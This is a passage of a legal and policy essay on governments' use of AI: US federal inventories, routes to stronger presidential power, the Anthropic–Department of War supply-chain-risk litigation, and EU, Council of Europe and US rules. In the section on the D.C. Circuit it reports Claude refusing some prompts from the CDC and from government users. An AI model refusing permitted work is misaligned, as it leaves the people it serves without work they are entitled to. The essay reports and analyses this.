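Federal agencies must publish a list of their uses of AI every year. The latest list, for 2025, contains 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the growth over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69% because it starts from a higher total for 2024. Even the lower figure partly reflects better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that it had mainly changed what it reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

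The lists leave out AI use by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as well as DOGE's own AI projects. These uses matter most for a study of unchecked power. Of the listed uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, nearly 60% were pilots or had not started.

Agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses of AI, a category that the Trump administration has narrowed. Under President Joe Biden, the stricter rules applied if AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome that affected people's rights or safety. They now apply only if AI is the "principal basis" for the outcome, so an agency can avoid them by saying an official also considered other things. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the stricter category, including nine in law enforcement. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required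 information about precautions.

In a few cases, the government uses AI to check its own work against the president's wishes. An agency of the health department has AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with Trump's orders on diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, has suggested using AI more widely to keep agencies' work consistent with "presidential intent", but this is only a suggestion so far.

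### Five routes to a stronger presidency

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that AI could enlarge presidential power in five ways under existing law. Four would extend what a president can do, and the fifth would give the president more control over the people and systems that carry it out.

A president can claim emergency powers directly from the Constitution, as Abraham Lincoln did when he blockaded Southern ports, or use powers that Congress has delegated in advance. Courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency, so in practice the limit on these powers has been the end of the emergency. Rozenshtein expects hostile states to use AI to attack power grids and banks so often that a president could treat the emergency as permanent. The courts may be less deferential than he feared when he spoke in October 2025. One of his examples was the tariffs Trump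 had imposed under an emergency law. In February 2026, after importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year, the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow them.

**Near-total enforcement.** Governments have never had enough staff to pursue every breach of the law, and courts have accepted this. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review such refusals, because an agency has to decide where its limited money and staff will do the most good. The Court also said that an agency declining to act is not using its coercive power over anyone. Judges can still review a refusal if Congress has set rules for when the agency must act.

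If AI makes enforcement cheap, the argument from limited resources no longer holds. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and Rozenshtein expects a future president to argue that this permits, or even requires, action against every offender. Treating all offenders alike might also satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. But Congress set many penalties on the assumption that few people would face them. Suppose a million people a year break a minor rule, the fine is $500 and officials have time for 5,000 cases. Offenders pay an average of $2.50 each. If software catches everyone, the average rises to $500, although Congress has not changed the law.

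A president who can detect every offence can choose which ones to punish, and this selective enforcement seems to me a greater danger than punishing them all. Officials could search for offences by the president's opponents and ignore the same offences by supporters. *Heckler* would make the decision to ignore supporters' offences hard to challenge. A defendant can claim selective prosecution, but has to show that prosecutors had a discriminatory motive and spared others in the same position. The software's records might prove this if a court could get them.

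**Mass messaging.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict other people's speech but leaves it largely free to express its own views as often as it likes. Until now, the cost of writing and sending messages has limited how many it could send. Rozenshtein imagines a president who responds to a scandal with millions of messages, each tailored to its reader, and persuades social media companies to hide news of congressional hearings. Getting companies to hide news goes beyond the government's right to speak, since forcing them to suppress speech would violate the First Amendment.

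**Secrecy around opaque systems.** The law professor Ashley Deeks calls AI a "double black box" when even its developers cannot fully explain it and the government uses it in secret programmes. Congress depends on the executive for information about such programmes, and the government can ask courts to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. The Pentagon's policy of requiring AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" offers little protection where no outsider can check whether a use is lawful. AI could also make the executive branch more powerful while the president loses control of it. In Rozenshtein's example, a military AI detects a foreign intrusion and disables the attacker's air defences within three minutes. The president learns of it over breakfast, and congressional leaders hear about it from the news.

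**AI could give a president central control of every official decision.** Nearly three million people work for the executive branch, too many for any president to supervise. In a thought experiment by Rozenshtein, the government trains a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, then uses it to check whether every memo and draft rule agrees with the president's views. The model could also predict the president's opinion on matters the president had never considered, such as the labelling of organic food. Federal employees have few privacy rights in their work messages, and if the government used a model that anyone can download, the developer could not refuse.

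### Whom the president may fire

The last of these routes would put into practice the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. The theory starts from the Constitution's statement that the executive power "shall be vested in a President". One person cannot carry out all the laws, so others must exercise that power on the president's behalf. Supporters argue that the president can be responsible for what these people do only if able to dismiss them.

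For most of the last century the Supreme Court accepted the theory only in part. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) it held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) it allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business, from dismissal without good cause. Congress gave the heads of dozens of other agencies similar protection.

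In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming that either had done anything wrong. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the commission's members from being fired at will. The majority relied on the framers' choice of a single president in 1787 and on a debate in the first Congress, in which Madison argued that the power to remove officers belonged to the president. Because the commission makes binding rules and brings cases against companies, the majority considered its power executive and held that the president must be able to fire its members at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution does not mention this power and that Congress had created independent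 agencies since 1887.

Congress could respond by taking powers back from these agencies. But the president would probably veto such a law, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion, so it would need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, by allowing Lisa Cook, one of its governors, to stay in office while she contests her dismissal. The Congressional Research Service interprets this as upholding the governors' legal protection in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not given Cook a proper chance to answer the charges against her.

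The justices have not decided whether a president can also fire ordinary civil servants at will. The administration has dismissed some of them, including Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, by citing only Article II, the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency. Judge Jesse Furman ruled in her case in October 2026 that such firings violate both the separation of powers and civil service law, according to Wagner's report on the ruling. He had observed in an earlier decision in the case, quoted in SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman*, that such removals of career staff "were not a thing" when Congress passed the current law in 1978. A judge in Virginia has also rejected the administration's argument, in the case of a dismissed emergency-management official. A full federal appeals court agreed in June 2026 to hear a similar case, which concerns two immigration judges, according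 to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026).

Even if civil servants win these cases, the rules that protect their jobs would not stop the government from giving their work to AI. A president who cannot fire a reluctant lawyer could have AI write the legal memo instead.

### Four structural risks

In the article introduced earlier, O'Keefe and colleagues name four risks to the rule of law if AI does the work of the executive branch: less resistance to unlawful orders, fewer leaks, action too fast for the courts, and unclear attribution. Events since 2025 give some early evidence on each.

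DOGE's grant cuts show how AI can reduce resistance within an agency without replacing all its staff. Specialists normally reviewed grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities, and they might have objected to cancelling an anthology of Jewish fiction as DEI. With ChatGPT, a few outsiders could go through the list of grants without relying on those specialists. However, people still chose what to ask ChatGPT and sent the cancellation notices, and any of them could have refused.

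**Leaks** have continued because people still do most of the government's work. A source gave ProPublica the code for the contracts program, which showed how it worked. In April 2025 an IT worker at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, told Congress that DOGE staff had unlawfully accessed its case files. The press reported these allegations the next day, according to GAO. Official auditors have had more trouble getting information. MeriTalk reports that the president's office did not answer GAO's requests for DOGE's training records and financial disclosures. Two of the six agencies where GAO examined DOGE's access disputed GAO's right to investigate, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

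If AI does more of the work, there may also be fewer records to leak. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that guidance from August 2026 leaves agencies to decide case by case what they must keep. Records can help people challenge a government years later, as in Australia, where old legal memos helped Robodebt's victims reopen their settlement.

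The courts were already too slow for DOGE's modest use of AI. Judge McMahon's ruling came 13 months after the grant notices, and orders limiting access to data cannot retrieve copies that staff have already made. Faster government action would make this worse, although the ChatGPT step accounted for only a small part of the 13 months, most of which was spent on litigation.

**Unclear attribution** is still mostly a predicted problem. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a government could use AI agents to hack a rival politician without anyone being able to prove who sent them. In the NEH case, everyone knew which officials had acted, and the only dispute was whether ChatGPT's role excused them.

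### The case for presidential control

Voters elect the president but not civil servants, so they cannot remove officials who quietly obstruct a policy that won an election. The majority in *Slaughter* made this central to its reasoning, quoting Madison's hope for a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president, and from the president to the community. An AI system that faithfully carried out the president's wishes would strengthen that chain. Slow procedures also hold up lawful programmes as well as giving courts time to stop unlawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a more capable executive could bring real benefits, but disagree among themselves about how large a part AI should play in government.

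This argument is convincing where the law leaves a decision to the president, but much weaker where Congress, which voters also elect, has already decided. Congress had set what the NEH could spend its money on, and DOGE replaced those purposes with the president's priorities. A system trained only to predict what the president wants would make the same substitution many times a day, with no official to notice the conflict with the law.

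Slow adoption is another reason to doubt Rozenshtein's forecast. He cites a ninefold increase in the government's use of generative AI in one year, but the figure appears to come from GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), which counted a rise at 11 agencies from only 32 uses in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Agencies also struggle to hire specialists, and Brookings found only 160 advertisements for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026. Agencies must also plan their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available.

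These obstacles slow large, carefully tested systems much more than improvised ones. One engineer built DOGE's contracts program, and for the NEH grants DOGE used a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser. By the budget office's count, more than three quarters of the largest federal agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot by the end of 2025.

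## Anthropic against the US Department of War

A company that sells AI to a government can set conditions on its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself. The US Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, would not accept these conditions and responded in early 2026 by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts. One ruled for the company in August 2026, and the other for the government in September.

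### The two conditions

The two sides agree on most of what happened. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Military users had looser terms than the public and could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

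In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to its own AI platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without a human. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons, but the objection to surveillance would stand until the law changed.

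On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, turned the demand into a general policy by ordering the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the rest of the government and the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

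Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off Claude within hours.

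The department wrote its justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, produced a four-page risk memo dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft of a contract.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Both statutes let the government exclude an information technology supplier as a supply chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

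Congress passed the older law, section 3252, after worrying in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Anthropic challenged this designation, together with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders, before Judge Lin in California.

The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the law blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. It covers "any person", adversary or not, who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use. Challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

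On 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, Judge Lin suspended the orders challenged in her case. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it obeyed the injunction while the case went on. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act, but it agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war.

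### Judge Lin's judgment

On 27 August Judge Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on every claim except the separation-of-powers claim, but she ruled for some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the orders.

Judge Lin's free speech ruling treated the orders as retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. On the government's reasons, she relied mainly on officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

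The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin did not accept this, because the department had worked under the two limits for two years without calling them a security risk. It first did so after newspapers had reported the dispute.

Courts usually give the government more leeway over the speech of its employees and contractors than over other people's. Judge Lin held that this leeway did not apply, because forbidding private companies to deal with one another goes far beyond managing a contract. She also held that Anthropic would have won even if it had applied. At a hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

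The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally entitles people to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives them of liberty or property. Damage to reputation alone does not count as such a deprivation, but Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal work. It learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

With earlier notice, Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, where he assumed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems. The model does not change by itself, and the department tests each new version before using it.

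The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from doing business with Anthropic. Judge Lin held that the designation was also unlawful, because section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to determine that milder measures would not work, but the record contains only bare statements that none was available. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

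Judges can also set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if it lacks a reasoned and genuine explanation. Judge Lin found signs that the department's explanation was a pretext. Hegseth had announced the decision before anyone wrote down the reasons, and the reasons then changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Meanwhile, the government kept negotiating with Anthropic and later discussed working with it on Mythos, a new model with uses in cybersecurity.

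The judgment leaves the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. It may also give limited help to the next company in Anthropic's position, because the government made this case unusually easy to prove. Trump and Hegseth publicly expressed their anger at Anthropic when they announced the punishment. If they had prepared a careful record first and said nothing about the company's politics, Judge Lin would have had much less evidence of retaliation.

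### Why the separation-of-powers claim failed

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

Judge Lin rejected the claim largely because of how Anthropic had argued it. The company mentioned four federal contracting statutes as examples but did not claim that Trump had broken any particular one. The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that exceeding statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly gone beyond any power the Constitution itself gives a president, and its passing reference to Congress's control of spending was not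 enough.

Losing this claim made little difference to Anthropic, since its victories on free speech and due process were enough to stop the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. But those victories rested on Anthropic's own rights, and nobody in the case represented Congress's interests. The loss matters more for future cases. If a president ordered every agency to drop one AI supplier and switch to a more obedient one, without punishing anyone for speaking, the free speech ruling would not help, and the judgment leaves open whether the president has that power.

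### A limit that existed only on paper

Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of vetoing them. Its usage policy for the department was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce through the software. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts either. The military version of Claude includes a tool that scores prompts for risk, but the tool cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

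This finding weakens the government's complaint about a veto, but it also shows that the limits gave the public little protection, like the written limits on power that Madison called "parchment barriers". If officials had used Claude to monitor Americans in secret, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak. It could then have sued for breach of contract or refused to supply the next model, but the surveillance would already have happened.

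Because of limits trained into it, a model may refuse a task even when the contract allows it. Judge Lin described a case from 2025 in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign of malice. The D.C. Circuit took such refusals more seriously.

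### The D.C. Circuit sides with the government

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk covered by the Act.

Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Judge Lin had given this episode less weight. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use in a comment to a software vendor, but the company did nothing to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the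 department that Anthropic had no objection.

The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to respond. The Act requires advance notice but lets an agency head delay it when national security is urgently at stake.

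At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority worried that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this is true of every large AI model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others in this respect. If unpredictability were enough to justify excluding a supplier, the department could exclude any AI supplier it chose.

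The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, made a better argument by focusing on trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). A company that has refused two uses might refuse a third once the military depends on its product. This is a good reason to avoid relying on Anthropic, but it is far from evidence that the company would sabotage anything.

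Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the word "not" is probably missing from the summary.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
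|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings and the formal designation | Exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
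| Notice | Had to come first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Orders unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The difference in wording could explain why the courts disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. Judge Lin was also reviewing much broader orders, which affected agencies and companies with no role in defence. But the courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from much the same events. In practice, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them, while Judge Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business.

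Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements show what threats it had in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral.

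On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

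### Should a supplier be able to say no?

Voters can remove a president who uses the military badly, but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth objected to letting "unelected tech executives" decide what the armed forces may do. His objection applies whether or not these particular limits are wise, since another company might refuse to let the military use its AI to defend an ally. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

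However, if the department finds a supplier's conditions unacceptable, it can buy from someone else. Amodei had offered to help it switch. The government answered that cancelling its own contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. This concern is reasonable and could justify telling contractors not to use Claude in military work, but not forbidding them to deal with Anthropic at all or making civilian agencies stop using Claude.

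Anthropic's position is strongest on surveillance. "Any lawful use" protects the public only as far as the law does, and much surveillance law was written when people had to do the watching. An agency might lawfully hold millions of messages and location records, too many for its staff to read. An AI model could read them all and profile every person in them without any change in the law. A company that refuses to help gives legislators time to decide whether to allow this.

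But a company can gain that time only if its competitors also refuse. In Weingast's model, a citizen who resists a ruler alone takes a risk and changes nothing, and Anthropic was in a similar position. Within hours of the break, its rival OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told staff in a memo that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", according to a press report cited in Judge Lin's order. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

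The size of the threatened penalty makes a joint refusal less likely. By refusing, Anthropic risked losing an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It estimated that the full set of orders would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the value of that agreement. Judge Lin's injunction removed most of that threat, but some pressure could remain. She pointed out that the department has enough freedom in choosing contractors to enforce Hegseth's ban quietly, by giving no new work to companies that deal with Anthropic.

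### What Congress and the courts left undecided

Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell the relevant congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not have worked. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters without this explanation. The government argued that the omission was harmless because Congress had not asked for more information. Judge Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what Congress would have done if Hegseth had informed it properly. The committees could see that the explanation was missing, but a private company had to sue to enforce the secretary's duty to them.

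Anthropic was unusually well placed to sue. It had lawyers ready to file within ten days, the orders against it were public, and it could show large losses. People under secret surveillance would have none of these advantages, much like the Dutch residents who did not know that SyRI had flagged them. The courts' speed in this case is therefore a poor guide to how quickly they would stop the uses of AI that worried Anthropic.

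Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's lawsuits concerned only how the government had treated the company. Even if Anthropic won completely on rehearing, the department could still seek the same services from another company, within any limits set by existing statutes on surveillance and military AI. Only legislation could make Anthropic's two conditions binding regardless of which company supplies the AI.

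## Laws on governments' own use of AI

A law can limit how a government uses AI, whichever company supplies it. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed law of this kind, although most of its rules for officials do not apply yet. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member countries, has written a treaty that is not in force. The United States has a few statutes and many presidential instructions, which any president can withdraw.

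### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 treats AI largely as a product and sets rules for organisations that supply or use it, including public authorities. It bans some uses and allows others, which it labels "high-risk", only if officials take precautions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text.

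The bans that matter most for officials have applied since February 2025. Officials may not use AI to rate people's social behaviour and then penalise them in an unrelated part of life. Nor may they use it to predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, or to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras.

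The EU AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions: looking for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. The country must first pass a law that allows these uses, and the police need permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. That body may approve only what is strictly necessary and must limit the time, the place and the people sought. In an emergency the police can start first and request permission within 24 hours, but the Act sets no deadline for the decision. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. No rule required the government to ask a court before it started Robodebt, which ran for more than four years.

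The ban covers only live recognition. If police film a demonstration and search the footage for faces the next day, the search falls under the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules start in December 2027 and will forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime. Until then, data protection law limits such searches.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list of high-risk uses. It includes AI that helps officials grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, judge the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, or examine asylum claims. It also covers AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, and AI intended to influence how people vote, though not software that merely organises a campaign. Suppliers of these systems must test them, document them and design them so that a person can overrule them. Public authorities must assess the effects on people's rights before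 using one, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation.

The Dutch childcare model, which learned from past applications whom to investigate, would clearly be high-risk. But a government can also do a great deal of harm with software too simple to count as AI, and the Act might not cover Robodebt at all. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and Robodebt divided annual income by 26 using a rule set by officials.

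The high-risk rules were due to apply to the uses on this list from August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it attributed the delay to late technical standards and national governments' slowness in setting up supervision. According to the amendments published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A welfare agency could therefore keep using an unsafe system until then without breaking these rules.

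A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether to fine its own public authorities at all. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the supervision behind these fines "highly fragmented and decentralized". The European Commission's AI Office supervises many companies that build systems on their own general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise the police forces and agencies that use those systems. If the AI Office needs to see a public authority's data, a national authority must help it.

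Equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights may demand the documents that the Act requires. Under the 2026 amendments, they request them from the national AI supervisor, which must get any it lacks from the supplier or the agency. This is better evidence than the Australian Ombudsman had on Robodebt, which was largely officials' own account, though the supplier and the agency still write the documents.

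The Act's largest gap is that it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. It therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, one of the two uses at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, or mass surveillance by an intelligence service. The Act does cover police who borrow an intelligence service's system to investigate ordinary crime, so a government that dislikes the rules has a reason to leave the work with the intelligence service. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 that governments cannot escape EU rules on telephone data merely by invoking national security. The AI Act's exemption is more explicit than the one in that case, so the ruling may be of limited help in challenging it.

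### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the only one of these laws that mentions the separation of powers. Countries that join must take measures to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also assess AI's risks before and during use, set up independent oversight, and give people enough information to challenge decisions made with AI.

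These duties are broad, and each country decides how to meet them. The convention does not ban any particular use of AI, though governments must consider whether to ban some. No international court enforces it. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the countries that have joined, so pressure would come mainly from other governments and from national courts that choose to rely on the text.

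The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries need not apply it to national security either, although security agencies are still supposed to respect human rights law and democratic institutions. For private companies, a country can either apply the treaty's principles or take other measures. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act for this, so the treaty will change little for companies there.

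The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Ukraine. The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden. By October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May. To take effect, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three because the EU is not a member.

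### US statutes and presidential memoranda

Congress has passed few laws that restrict what federal agencies may do with AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires most agencies to list their uses of AI, but only for five years. It also directed the White House budget office to write guidance for agencies and left most of the content up to that office.

Under the current guidance, a memorandum from April 2025, agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, make sure people can intervene, and stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive them, and national security systems are exempt. People harmed by a breach cannot sue under the memorandum. The Trump administration used the memorandum to narrow the definition of "high-impact" without a vote in Congress, and a later president could widen it again in the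 same way.

Presidents can also decide which AI the government buys. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" clauses, which led to the dispute with Anthropic, also needed no approval from Congress.

The 2023 version of a Pentagon directive requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it but must notify Congress within 30 days of any change. In the defence act for 2025, Congress also required the department to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved. The same act states that AI should not compromise the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but it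 sets no penalty for violations.

The strongest statutes cover surveillance, though they predate modern AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before officials wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. It regulates how the government collects messages more than what software does with them afterwards. Agencies can also buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a court order. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. In October 2024, President Biden forbade national security agencies to use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech. That rule was in a presidential framework, so his successor could drop it without anyone else's approval.

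A president acting alone can therefore rewrite the precautions for high-impact AI, the terms of AI contracts and the policy on autonomous weapons. Only an act of Congress can remove the requirements to get court orders for wiretaps, list AI uses and report on weapons. Apart from the wiretap law, the rules that a president cannot change alone mostly require disclosure, while the rules that limit what the government does are the easiest to change.

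| | EU AI Act | Framework Convention | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids officials to do | Specific uses, such as most live facial recognition by police | No specific use; countries must protect rights and institutions | Few uses; mainly requires precautions and reports |
| Who enforces it | National authorities, and the AI Office for some suppliers | Each country's own oversight bodies | The budget office and the agencies themselves; courts for wiretaps |
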